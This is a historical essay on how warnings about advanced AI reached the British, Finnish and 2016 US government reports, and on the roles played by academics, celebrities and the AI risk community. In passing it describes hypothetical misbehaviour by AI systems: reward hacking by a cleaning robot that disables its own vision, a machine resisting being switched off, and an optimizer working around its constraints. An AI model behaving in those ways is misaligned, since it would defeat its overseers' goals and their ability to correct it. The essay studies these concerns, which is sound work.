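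He published a short report, written with Claire Craig, the director of his office, and a much longer volume of evidence by outside experts. The Government Office for Science's *Innovation* (2014) lists Ord as a research fellow at the Oxford Martin School and Beckstead as a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the university's philosophy department. FHI called both of them its own researchers. In the same volume, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER contributed a case study on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the earth's climate. They mentioned AI as another technology that a country probably could not deploy only within its own borders.

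Walport wrote that he had drawn on a broad range of experts and academics, but he didn't explain why he chose these particular ones. The Oxford Martin School was FHI's parent organization. The school's director, Ian Goldin, wrote another chapter, and the heads of two of its programs wrote a case study about insecticides. Ord and Beckstead's invitation may well have come through the school, which would make it a routine academic connection, but this is a guess.

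In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) agreed with Walport that new technology had done far more good than harm, but they thought this record might be misleading because the most dangerous technologies had not arrived yet. They defined an existential risk as one that threatens humanity with premature extinction or with the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

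To show that such risks come mainly from people, Beckstead and Ord first estimated the risk from nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out in each century, our chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 1.8%. *Homo erectus* lasted about 18,000 centuries, and its chance of surviving that long at a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century would have been about 2.7%. (Beckstead and Ord put both figures below 2%, a slip that does not affect the argument.) The natural risk is therefore probably lower than these rates. The record for technological risk is much shorter, but worrying. They quoted John F. Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis had been "between one out of three and even".

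They were more cautious about AI. They reported the survey of the 100 most-cited researchers but warned against taking it at face value, because people who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society, predictions about AI had a mixed record, the probabilities were only personal degrees of confidence, and just 29 of the 100 had replied.

The median respondent reportedly gave the five outcomes probabilities of 20%, 40%, 19%, 13% and 8%, with the 8% for existential catastrophe. These figures are probably averages, because they add up to exactly 100%, as averages would and medians might not. If so, a few very worried people could account for much of the 8%.

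Beckstead and Ord also had to deal with academics who disagreed. In February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had sponsored a meeting of about 20 leading researchers to discuss the social effects of their work. They were skeptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, and one group suggested telling the public how unlikely these radical outcomes were. The researchers still wanted more work on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems.

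Beckstead and Ord replied that the meeting had included nobody who held the concerns it discussed, and that the panel had not explained its skepticism. The panel had instead implied that the worry came from laypeople and science fiction. That was hard to maintain now that Russell shared the worry and many of the surveyed researchers gave very bad outcomes a more than negligible probability. Beckstead and Ord also doubted that anyone had real expertise in the long-term future of AI. That doubt applies equally to the panel and the survey, so it supports only a modest conclusion. They concluded that because nobody could rule out the risk, the government should investigate it and include it in its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems.

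They added, as Musk would in 2017, that governments could not rely on trial and error to manage such risks.

Walport and Craig (2014), in *Innovation*, discussed Beckstead and Ord's chapter in part of one paragraph. They told readers to be careful of the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology might set off unforeseen events and endanger the human race. They wrote that Beckstead and Ord had described a "very narrow class of risk", about which there was little evidence, and agreed that in such cases "we must constantly scan the horizon". But they also wrote that people had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire, and "the rest is history". They did not mention AI. Their formal recommendations covered the national risk register, regulators, risk research and scientific advice in the European Union, but not existential risk.

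Few people in government may have read the chapter. Walport launched the report at the Institute for Government, a think tank, with two of the report's contributors. According to the Institute for Government's *Innovation*, neither had written about existential risk. The report was the Government Office for Science's most popular publication of 2014–15 outside its Foresight program, with 7,917 page views, but that figure does not show how many people read chapter 10 of the companion volume. The office said the report had influenced European regulation and the coordination of research on risk.

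The chapter is a strong example of academic standing getting a claim into an official publication, but it does little to show that the claim had any effect. Walport's office also printed a disclaimer that the chapters expressed their authors' personal views.

### The open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI, after holding a conference in Puerto Rico. According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the early signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and AI safety researchers. Among them were Russell, Tom Dietterich (then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research and the three founders of DeepMind. Bostrom, Hawking and Musk also signed.

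The signatories asked for research into how to make AI systems reliable and good for society, and wanted economists, lawyers and philosophers to take part. They did not ask for regulation. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), a separate document, gave examples of such research.

The open letter answered the complaint that only outsiders were worried. Six years earlier the association's panel had wanted to reassure the public, but now the association's president had signed the letter. The association's journal, *AI Magazine*, reprinted it, and an editor's note in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) put the number of signatures at nearly 7,000, many of them from the association's own fellows. The LessWrong user who tried to explain the White House's interest in AI the following year listed an open letter,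 presumably this one, among the causes.

But people could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument, because calling for research on pitfalls did not commit them to a view of how bad the pitfalls were. Horvitz signed it and was playing down the risks later that month. An official could fairly conclude from the letter that leading researchers considered AI safety a proper subject for public funding, but not that they expected to lose control of their machines.

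### The Stanford report

Academic standing could also work against the claim. On 1 September 2016, six weeks before the White House published its report, Stanford University released *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. It came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which plans to assess the field about every five years. Horvitz conceived the study and modeled it on the 2009 meeting he had organized. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, chaired a panel of 17 from universities and companies, including specialists in law and economics. The panel wrote partly for governments.

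The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". They wrote that nobody had built machines with their own long-term goals and intentions, and that nobody was likely to soon. In the overview they went further, saying that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". They also warned that approaching AI mainly with fear might slow the technology or drive it underground, and so obstruct work on making it safe.

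Beckstead and Ord had in effect answered the panel two years earlier, in their reply to the 2009 meeting. Their complaint about missing reasons also applies to the panel's remark about superhuman robots, since the panelists gave no argument for it in the overview. The panelists did give a reason for seeing no imminent threat, but it only partly addresses Bostrom and Russell's worry about misstated goals, which does not depend on machines having intentions of their own.

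The judgement about an imminent threat also covered only life in a typical North American city up to 2030, because the committee that commissioned the study had set those limits. The most-cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey had put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2050, so most of them could have agreed with the panel about 2030 and still thought the problem deserved study. GeekWire's coverage reflected the time limit, telling readers to put away their *Terminator* nightmares "at least for the next 15 years".

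The warning about fear is a better argument, and it resembles what Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence told the White House that summer. It counts against Musk's talk of demons, but much less against Beckstead and Ord, who had asked the government only to investigate and keep watch, or against the open letter, whose signatories wanted more safety research.

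## The case that the AI risk community supplied the people

Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote for the British government's chief scientific adviser as Oxford academics, but through FHI they also belonged to the AI risk community. Beckstead later worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. While there, he answered questions for the *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, a career guide by the FHI researcher Miles Brundage. Asked for three people who could supervise a doctorate in AI policy, he named only the political scientist Allan Dafoe and said he didn't know many others who were taking students.

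The best argument for the community's role starts with the shortage of people who understood AI risk. Universities were publicly associated with the subject but hardly taught it, so anyone who knew it well enough to advise a government had probably learned it through the community. Famous or titled people could get officials' attention, but someone still had to write submissions, meet officials and take jobs in agencies.

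The network's submissions to the White House and the Commons committee in 2016 fit this account, but anyone could send a submission. Cases where a government paid, met or employed community members are better evidence.

### An Oxford project with Finnish money

Sebastian Farquhar led the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration between the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement. On 8 and 9 February 2016, the project brought twenty academics and policymakers from Britain, the United States, Germany, Finland and Sweden to Oxford to discuss how governments should handle existential risks. FHI said that researchers from the institute and the project had settled most of the broad aims beforehand. The guests then proposed concrete steps and ranked them by impact and by how easy they would be to carry out. Their three favorites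 were side-events at conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics.

The researchers also held a full-day workshop in Helsinki with several government agencies. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they then had meetings at the Office of the President and with officials in policy planning and arms control. The institute did not say whether the president attended. The Finnish foreign ministry sponsored this work, which aimed to bring existential risk to the international community "through diplomatic networks". This was unusually good access for a small group, and its members had chosen the subject themselves.

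The main product was the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), which Farquhar wrote with five colleagues, including Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also gave evidence to Parliament. They thanked the Finnish ministry for its funding and advice. They argued that governments would predictably do too little about such risks. A country that prevents a global catastrophe pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Most of the people who would benefit have not been born and cannot vote. People are also bad at responding to large numbers. In a 1992 study, three groups were willing to pay $80, $78 and $88 to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds.

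The Finnish foreign ministry had paid for the report by Farquhar and his colleagues, which included a short section on AI. They cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, warned that its sample was small, and added one figure from it, a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI. They thought a superintelligence might upset the balance between states or help people build other dangerous technologies. It might also be too opaque and powerful for anyone to ensure that it behaved well, in which case it could itself be an existential risk.

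AI then dropped out of the recommendations. The team began with 107 proposals and scored them on difficulty, value and the resources already devoted to them. They cut the list to 17, then 6, and then 3, which were to govern research on geoengineering, to plan for severe engineered pandemics, and to build international support for reducing existential risk in general. None of the shortlisted ideas in their appendix dealt specifically with AI, and they did not explain why. One of their filters removed ideas that mattered mostly to a single research community, which may have ruled out technical work on AI safety, but this is a guess.

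The university announced the report's launch at the Finnish Embassy in London and credited the report to "Oxford academics", in an announcement reposted by a site about carbon removal (carbondioxide-removal.eu's *Oxford University* (2017)). In the University of Oxford's press release, Farquhar argued for international cooperation and gave disease, climate change and nuclear winter as examples. He and his colleagues credited statements by Hawking, Musk and Gates, as well as by Rees and Bostrom, with having already drawn attention to existential risk.

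Finland is where the community has the best claim to have prompted a government's interest as well as supplied the answers. There is much less evidence of results. FHI's accounts of the project mention meetings and a report, but no Finnish policy on AI.

### Jason Matheny at IARPA

Unlike the Oxford researchers, Jason Matheny held a senior government job when the White House took up AI in 2016. He directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops new technology for the US intelligence agencies. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*, he became director in 2015, after serving there as a program manager, associate office director and office director. Before joining IARPA he was a colleague of Bostrom at Oxford, where he was FHI's director of research and studied existential risk.

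*Jason Matheny*, a biography published by CSET, the Georgetown University research center he later founded, credits him with co-leading the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the White House released in 2016. Brundage noted in his career guide that the plan discusses safety among other things. Matheny joined the White House's Select Committee on AI when it began in 2018.

If the claim about the plan is right, it is the strongest single piece of evidence for the community's role. Someone who had worked on human extinction at FHI helped run the group that set priorities for federal AI research. He could have influence without being invited to a hearing or quoted. An official in that position can add a paragraph to a draft, or keep one from being cut, without leaving a public trace.

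However, the claim comes from an organization he founded, and "co-led" means he shared the job. Even if he co-led the work, he may not have written the passages on safety. OSTP had already asked the public about safety and control, so the subject might well have been in the plan without him. Drafts of the plan, or minutes of the group that wrote it, could settle this.

Matheny also probably does not count as community-trained. He had a doctorate in applied economics and a master's degree in public health from Johns Hopkins, and an MBA from Duke. He had worked at the World Bank, Princeton and the Center for Biosecurity, and had co-founded two biotechnology companies. The network may have shaped his interest in AI risk, but an intelligence agency could have hired him on that record without caring about FHI, and he then rose through IARPA's own ranks.

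His credentials also looked academic. The museum's page and the U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), published when he testified before a House committee, both list Oxford University as his employer. A federal colleague who read such a biography would have seen that he had worked at a famous university, and might never have heard of the AI risk community.

### How to get a job in AI policy

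In 2017 members of the community began to publish advice for people who might take jobs like Matheny's. Brundage's guide came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that grew out of effective altruism and advises people on using their careers to do good. *Miles Brundage on the world’s desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017) introduced a podcast with him that June, just after the guide's launch. The organization has since revised the guide.

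Brundage distinguished short-term policy, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term policy for much more advanced AI. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work addressed the long-term problems. He thought those problems mattered more but often recommended starting with the short-term ones. Someone who worked on drones or automated weapons would gain skills, credibility and contacts to use later, when policy on more powerful systems became urgent.

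For long-term work in the US government, he suggested IARPA, OSTP, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. People who wanted to carry out policy could aim for the National Security Council or become analysts on a congressional committee, such as the House science committee. In Britain, they could work for an MP or join the civil service through its fast-track scheme. He also thought fellowships that place scientists in government and jobs at large AI companies were good ways in. Since nobody knew which office would matter most, he advised readers to build a reputation, seek increasingly senior posts, and be ready to move when power changed hands.

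Placing sympathetic people in public office is an ordinary method of political influence. 80,000 Hours published the plan openly online and named the agencies, though a critic could fairly object that voters and colleagues might not know about it. Brundage did not tell his readers what to do once they were in government, because he thought there were few good proposals to promote. He recommended research over advocacy for the moment, and expected that long-term policy would not need many practitioners for years.

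He had two other reasons for caution. Telling officials that advanced AI would give their country an advantage over its rivals, while saying too little about cooperation, could make an arms race more likely. Poor analysis or sensational language could also discredit the whole subject. The reaction to Musk's talk of demons had shown that this was a real danger.

Carrick Flynn made a fuller argument for waiting that September. He managed FHI's program on AI strategy and had done most of the institute's recruiting for over a year. He is a much clearer example of a community-trained person than Matheny. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Carrick Flynn* (2022), he had a law degree from Yale and had worked for public interest organizations in several countries. He joined FHI on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager, flying from the United States on four days' notice,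 and learned the subject there.

In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Flynn argued that a shortage of "disentanglement research" was holding up everything else. He meant research that turns vague, tangled problems into questions other people can study. One such problem is how AI development might unfold. It could be gradual, like industrialization, or sudden, and a policy that helps in one case could do harm in the other. He thought that few people were good at this work and that they were hard to identify in advance.

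He thought the community should avoid concrete proposals until they had made progress. He did not know whether governments should set up a national AI laboratory, tighten intellectual property law for machine learning, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong choice could be hard to undo, because legislators rarely reverse a law soon after passing it. He was willing to recommend only three things to governments with any confidence: funding safety research, committing to develop AI for the common good, and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, but Brundage doubted this idea because a big new project might leak information and make AI more political.

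Flynn urged his readers to study law, politics or international relations and to find influential positions, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once they knew from the research what to do.

One reader replied that waiting had drawbacks too. China had just published a national AI strategy, and think tanks in Washington were hiring people to work on AI. The reader argued that policymakers would act whether or not the specialists were ready, and that whoever joined the discussion early would frame it. If the people most worried about safety kept quiet, policy would be made with less thought. The objection is consistent with the timeline, since the White House had published its AI plans almost a year before Flynn wrote.

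Because the AI risk community told its members not to lobby yet, the lack of evidence of lobbying does not prove that the community was weak. But it can hardly take credit for policies it had decided not to propose.

### Students in Parliament

Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan belonged to the Cambridge Future of Sentience Society, a student group that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had helped to create in 2016. They studied how different countries represent the interests of future generations. According to CSER, they chose an all-party parliamentary group for Britain because it would have direct access to politicians and remain independent of the government.

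An all-party parliamentary group is an informal club of MPs and peers who share an interest. Unlike a select committee, it has no formal powers, and ministers need not reply to it. Outsiders often do its administrative work. The students created the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations in October 2017 and launched it in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Daniel Zeichner, the MP for Cambridge, was chair, and seventeen other MPs and peers joined him. CSER reported that students ran the secretariat.

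AI was one of several subjects on the agenda from the start. Angus Hanton, who campaigns for fairness between generations, reported in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018) that Martin Rees, who sat in the House of Lords, spoke at the launch about biological, cyber and AI risks. Hanton also noticed that the organizers' background was mainly in existential risk. The students themselves wrote, in an article that CSER excerpted, that they wanted to combat short-termism and focus on "extreme technological risks".

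Three students turned a research project into a standing group of legislators in about a year, which is a clear success for community-trained people. The group's organizers later estimated that it achieved one important policy change for roughly every £35,000 it spent, but they were judging their own work, and the results came after the launch. The group also relied on academic standing, since the students worked with a Cambridge research center and their best-known supporter was Rees.

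### Few offices and many university titles

The dates seriously weaken the case that the community supplied the people. The White House and the Commons committee published their reports in October 2016. The Finnish report, the career guides and the parliamentary group came later, so they can't explain why officials took an interest in 2016. That leaves the written submissions, the chapter in Walport's volume, the first Oxford workshop, and Matheny.

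Matheny is also the only one of these people who held a government post before 2018. In September 2017, Flynn described work on putting AI policy into practice as mostly stalled, and he treated jobs in government as preparation for later. As a recruiter, he had some reason to exaggerate the shortage of people, but he would hardly have written this if the community already had people throughout the agencies.

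Most of the others had university posts or support, and they used them. A defender of the community can reply that it created some of this standing itself, since Bostrom had founded FHI and Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the Cambridge center. That may be true, but officials were still responding to university standing, as the Finnish diplomats were when they came to a university event in Oxford.

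The case that the community supplied the content is much stronger. People from the network often wrote the careful statements governments received that advanced AI might escape human control, including those in Walport's volume, the Finnish report and the submissions from FHI and MIRI. Russell is the main exception. Without these writers, officials curious about Musk's warnings would have found far less to read that explained the argument and its weak points.

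The community's role was smaller and less organized than later careers make it look. In 2016, Flynn was a recent arrival at FHI who had started as its temporary office manager, and nobody had yet written a guide to this kind of career. Matheny later led technology policy at the White House and then ran the RAND Corporation, and Flynn joined the center Matheny had founded at Georgetown.

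## Whose warnings reached the White House reports of 2016

A small office did most of the White House's work on AI in 2016. It served the US chief technology officer, and most of its staff had come from industry or universities for a couple of years. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had exposed security flaws in voting machines, joined it in the spring of 2015, around the time the government discovered a breach of its personnel records. He spent less time on cybersecurity than he had expected and more on AI than on anything else. In an interview for Princeton University's *Returning from Washington, Felten seeks dialogue between technology and policy* (2017), he called himself the "quarterback" of the administration's AI initiative.

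Felten gave three motives for the AI reports. Companies such as Google and IBM were calling AI the most important subject they worked on. Researchers were describing machines that could do things that had seemed far off 15 or 20 years earlier, such as recognizing images about as well as a person. Hawking, Musk and others had raised the long-term worry that we might build a machine of superhuman intelligence "and lose control of our destiny". Felten said this public talk "motivates government taking a look", and described people reading and hearing things and "an institutional sense that we need to look into this".

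This is the strongest evidence that fame mattered, because it comes from the person who ran the work. But Felten listed the celebrities last of his three motives, and he might have acted on the other two alone. He did not mention an instruction from Obama or a meeting with Musk. Congress was probably not pushing him either, since the law professor Ryan Calo searched for congressional hearings on AI and found none before 2016.

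Felten himself was a skeptic. In January 2018 he gave a talk arguing that a sudden AI apocalypse was not foreseeable in the near future, according to its host, Santa Clara University (2018). He also wrote blog posts against the singularity, one of which Boing Boing excerpted in *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018). He used the example of chess, where computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, yet the best programs' Elo ratings had risen in almost a straight line. If exponential progress in the inputs gives only linear progress in the output, he reasoned, machines that improve themselves may not rapidly outpace humans.

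The example is weaker than it looks, because whether growth appears explosive depends partly on the scale. A player rated 100 Elo points above another should win about 64% of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in Elo rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

These posts came after the reports, but the October report had a footnote along the same lines. Its drafters called explosive growth in intelligence far from certain, and thought that machine intelligence might keep increasing gradually even after it surpassed ours. They belonged to a subcommittee that the National Science and Technology Council had chartered in May 2016. Felten co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies had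 seats, including the Pentagon, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees IARPA. A more senior committee reviewed the text and concurred. Outsiders could get a claim into the report only by persuading these officials, whether at a workshop, in writing or in a publication they happened to read.

### The Pittsburgh workshop

Fortune's *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that Felten had announced four public workshops, but OSTP held five, so accounts differ on the number. OSTP and Stanford University co-hosted the additional workshop in Palo Alto on 23 June, during a summit on entrepreneurship. The National Science and Technology Council listed all five and put total attendance at more than 2,000.

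The Pittsburgh workshop matters most here because it was about safety and control. Its co-host, Carnegie Mellon University (2016), illustrated this with the example of a self-driving car in a highway construction zone on a rainy night. That is a difficult problem in narrow AI, unrelated to superintelligence.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* gives the program for two days. OSTP co-sponsored the public day, 28 June, when 17 people spoke after the welcome. The program lists nine speakers from universities, four from companies and four from federal agencies. They included Tom Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and Jeannette Wing of Microsoft. Nobody represented FHI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute. Matheny, who had once worked at FHI, spoke as the director of IARPA.

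The organizers had put the AI risk community on the program of a smaller technical meeting the day before, which the university ran with one of its own security research groups. Felten spoke there, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei was first author on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the council later wrote that the paper's first author had spoken at the safety workshop, but the program lists him only at the technical meeting.

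An attendee who shared the community's worries took notes on both days. In this account, Horvitz told the technical meeting that scientists should engage with fears about superintelligence, which amused some of the audience. Mallah explained how a slight error in an AI's values could lead to a very bad outcome, and nobody asked him about it afterwards. Amodei thought it was too early to work directly on general AI. He saw the long-term fears as extreme versions of ordinary accidents, and thought anyone who wanted to address them should start with the safety of current systems. Most people there seemed to think long-term control was not a serious issue. One listener's notes are weak evidence, especially about the mood of a room, but the program supports their overall picture, since the people officials chose to hear in public were established computer scientists and engineers.

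The notes may also help explain where Obama got the idea of benchmarks for general AI, which his *Wired* interview left unclear. About two months before the interview, Matheny reportedly said at the public workshop that judging progress in machine learning mattered for global security, and that the government needed benchmarks to measure it. The president's staff could have picked up the idea from Matheny, but other researchers and officials were discussing it too.

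### The public's replies

When the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the replies to its request for information, Felten and Lyons (2016) thanked the public for its "insights and expertise." The respondents' expertise varied. In the published file of responses, *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (OSTP, 2016), an early correspondent asks for a replacement for the PDF, a truck driver warns that automation will end the job, and a theologian in Budapest proposes using the Kabbalah to give robots ancestral voices. The 161 responses came from fewer than 161 people, because one person sent three in a row and a student sent the same text twice.

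In three of the first 17 responses, people apparently writing only for themselves expressed fear of very advanced AI. Two cited *The Terminator*. The third feared what superintelligence would do "in hands of a few" and wanted Congress to put AI technology in the public domain. Someone else recommended "Clarke's three laws", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

In one of the *Terminator* letters, a citizen made a serious point by asking officials to imagine a machine that understood that people could turn it off and did not want them to. The citizen drew on the film and thought we were "screwed". Bostrom's institute called a closely related problem interruptibility, and Bostrom could offer a research paper on it.

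MIRI later published excerpts from 14 of the 161 responses, choosing ones that dealt with AI safety or the long-term future. Because MIRI selected them by subject and had a stake in it, the excerpts show which organizations took a position but not what share of all respondents worried about general AI.

| Senders | Who they were | View of general AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk community (5 responses) | FHI, the Future of Life Institute, Huw Price of Cambridge, and MIRI (2) | Potentially dangerous enough to justify research now |
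| Companies and laboratories (5) | Boeing, GoodAI, Google, OpenAI, X | Mixed, with most interested in safety research |
| Scientific societies (2) | AAAI and the ACM's AI group | Far off and doubtful |
| Business and policy groups (2) | US Chamber of Commerce, Niskanen Center | Speculative, or a misunderstanding |

Some companies took a different view from the Chamber of Commerce. Manuel Beltran of Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" and wanted long-term work on its ethics. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public money so that researchers could start early on building systems that learn what their users value, instead of having to react to serious problems later.

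Stephen Smith, who wrote for the AAAI, and Andrew Critch of MIRI disagreed on the main technical question. Smith thought that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and that AI researchers should learn from engineers, who already knew a lot about the problem. Critch expected a general AI to be such a powerful optimizer that it would find seemingly clever ways around its constraints. He wanted AI researchers to think like computer security specialists, who try to break their own systems to find loopholes. He also warned against developing superintelligent machines by building something and seeing what happened.

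Critch has the stronger argument for the systems he had in mind. A failed aircraft autopilot does not work around its backup, but a system that optimizes hard enough might do something equivalent. Smith was right about the systems of 2016, and his advice was more useful to officials making decisions that year.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute repeated Russell's warning about what objectives leave out, and blamed the gaps on unspoken knowledge that people forget to write down. He argued that profits would fund more and more research on what AI can do, while safety research would be short of money. Huw Price brought up I. J. Good, the British mathematician who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion. Good once estimated the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine by taking someone's valuation of the economist John Maynard Keynes, £100 billion, and multiplying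 it by a million. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

Smith wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could not keep up, such as in high-speed trading. But Nate Soares of MIRI, who feared AI far more, recommended against broad regulation. Smith, Soares, Aguirre and Goodfellow all wanted safety research. An official who skimmed these letters could have concluded that the experts disagreed about the future but agreed about what to fund.

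### What the drafters kept

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the main October report, gave a fair account of the fear that superintelligent machines could "exceed the ability of humanity to understand or control" and, at worst, leave humans extinct. It did not adopt the Chamber of Commerce's claim that such fears depend on machines becoming sentient. But it attributed the scenario to science fiction and to "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders", and contrasted it with a "more positive view", held by "many researchers", in which AI systems work as helpers and teammates.

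This made the disagreement look like one between businessmen and scientists. But Stuart Russell was a leading researcher who was worried, and the drafters knew his work, since they had used his textbook a page or two earlier to explain what AI is. So the passage shows Musk's influence on the question and doesn't visibly credit the academics who had made the argument properly. The report mentions the academics and the AI risk community elsewhere, mostly where their work served another purpose.

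The survey by Müller and Bostrom is one example. The drafters reported that 80% of respondents expected human-level general AI eventually, and that half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. They cited the survey to show how progress could be monitored, and suggested repeating such surveys often enough to see opinions change. They left out the respondents' estimates of the chance that AI would lead to catastrophe. They also said the survey was about general AI, although Müller and Bostrom had asked about something less demanding.

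A footnote in the same passage cites a 2014 paper by Stuart Armstrong of FHI, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. The drafters took from it that most of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 had expected general AI "in the next 20 years". They set this beside a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. MIRI, which called the paper its own, was pleased to see it cited. But the White House was using the community's own research as a reason to distrust forecasts of general AI, including, by implication, alarming ones.

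In the covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, gave their own forecast. They thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036.

The drafters gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" much more space and copied its full list of five problems. Amodei and five co-authors had published it in June 2016, and several workshop speakers referred to it. Each problem concerns a cleaning robot.

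- **Side effects:** It might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision.
- **Oversight:** It should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but people cannot check every item it throws away.
- **Exploration:** It should experiment with ways of mopping, without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
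- **Unfamiliar settings:** Habits it learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the clearest case of a warning that reached the White House reports intact. Its discussion of reward hacking described the same failure as Russell and Bostrom had, but in a cleaning robot that could do only minor damage. It helped that Google employees had co-written the paper, that Google and X both endorsed it in their submissions, and that officials could understand its examples without accepting any claims about superintelligence.

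Two of the four research topics Bostrom had proposed in his submission, oversight and reward hacking, also appear among the five. This route left out the other two. One was how to infer what people want when they are not perfectly rational, and the other was interruptibility, which bears most directly on losing control of a capable machine.

The drafters summed up the five problems as how to give machines common sense. That fits the wet mop but not reward hacking, because a robot that disables its own vision has understood its reward very well. They then recommended that AI and safety professionals work toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering", a remedy the skeptics also favored. The phrase could have come from Smith, who had asked for "AI Safety Engineering" by name, or from the Pittsburgh workshop, where the AAAI's president had spoken and to which the drafters credited the theme.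 Either way, it came from the field's main scientific society. Smith had also wanted the government to pay for the new discipline, but the recommendation asked only professionals and their societies to build it.

The drafters came closest to the long-term worry when they discussed warning signs. Officials had asked researchers how the government could recognize that general AI was approaching. Some said to watch for single systems that could handle broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all routine housework. Others said to look for one method that could replace several specialized ones. The rest named particular technical obstacles, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to something new. For example, a model that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian.

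Language models could do much the same by the early 2020s. Either the example was a poor sign of general AI, or the drafters expected general AI to arrive too late.

The report recommended that the subcommittee monitor milestones and report to senior officials, that the government watch for milestones in other countries, and that companies keep the government informed. The drafters worried that competition might make laboratories more secretive and progress harder to follow. They did not specify what officials should do when a milestone was reached, beyond reporting it.

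### "Almost exactly the same policies"

After describing the fear, the council's Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued, without claiming that the fears were wrong, that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" for the near to medium term whether they were right or not. If that is true, the government does not need to find out who is right to set those policies.

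The committee expected the policies to match because it thought work on today's security, privacy and safety problems was the best way to build the capacity to handle larger ones. Amodei reportedly said the same in Pittsburgh, on a day when Felten was also on the program. The committee added that the government should invest in research on longer-term capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed".

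Many of the most worried people could accept this. Consistent with its own advice, MIRI called the policies on general AI reasonable and the result "very promising". The argument also saved officials from choosing publicly between Bostrom and the AAAI.

That argument fails, though, if the case for even one important policy depends on whether the fears are justified. Speeding up AI is the most obvious candidate. The drafters reported that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and they argued for spending more. They quoted Jason Furman, the chairman of Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, whose biggest worry about AI was "that we do not have enough of" it. Pushing for faster progress is sensible if the fears are unfounded. If they are justified, it could bring dangerous machines before anyone knows how to control them, and the government would at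 least want to tie more of the money to safety.

The committee could have replied that hardly anyone was asking it to slow down. The Future of Life Institute itself argued that the way to win the race between technology and wisdom was to speed up wisdom by funding safety research, not to impede the technology, and Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center quoted this position with approval. That would be a fair reply about slowing down, but the committee would be conceding that the balance between safety research and other AI research matters, and the right balance depends on how dangerous one thinks general AI will be.

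International agreements raise a similar difficulty because they take a long time to make. Soares had recommended that governments encourage developers to cooperate across countries and companies, to avoid a race. A government that took the danger seriously would have had reason to start on this in 2016, even if general AI were decades away. The drafters recommended working with other countries, but on research, standards and sharing information.

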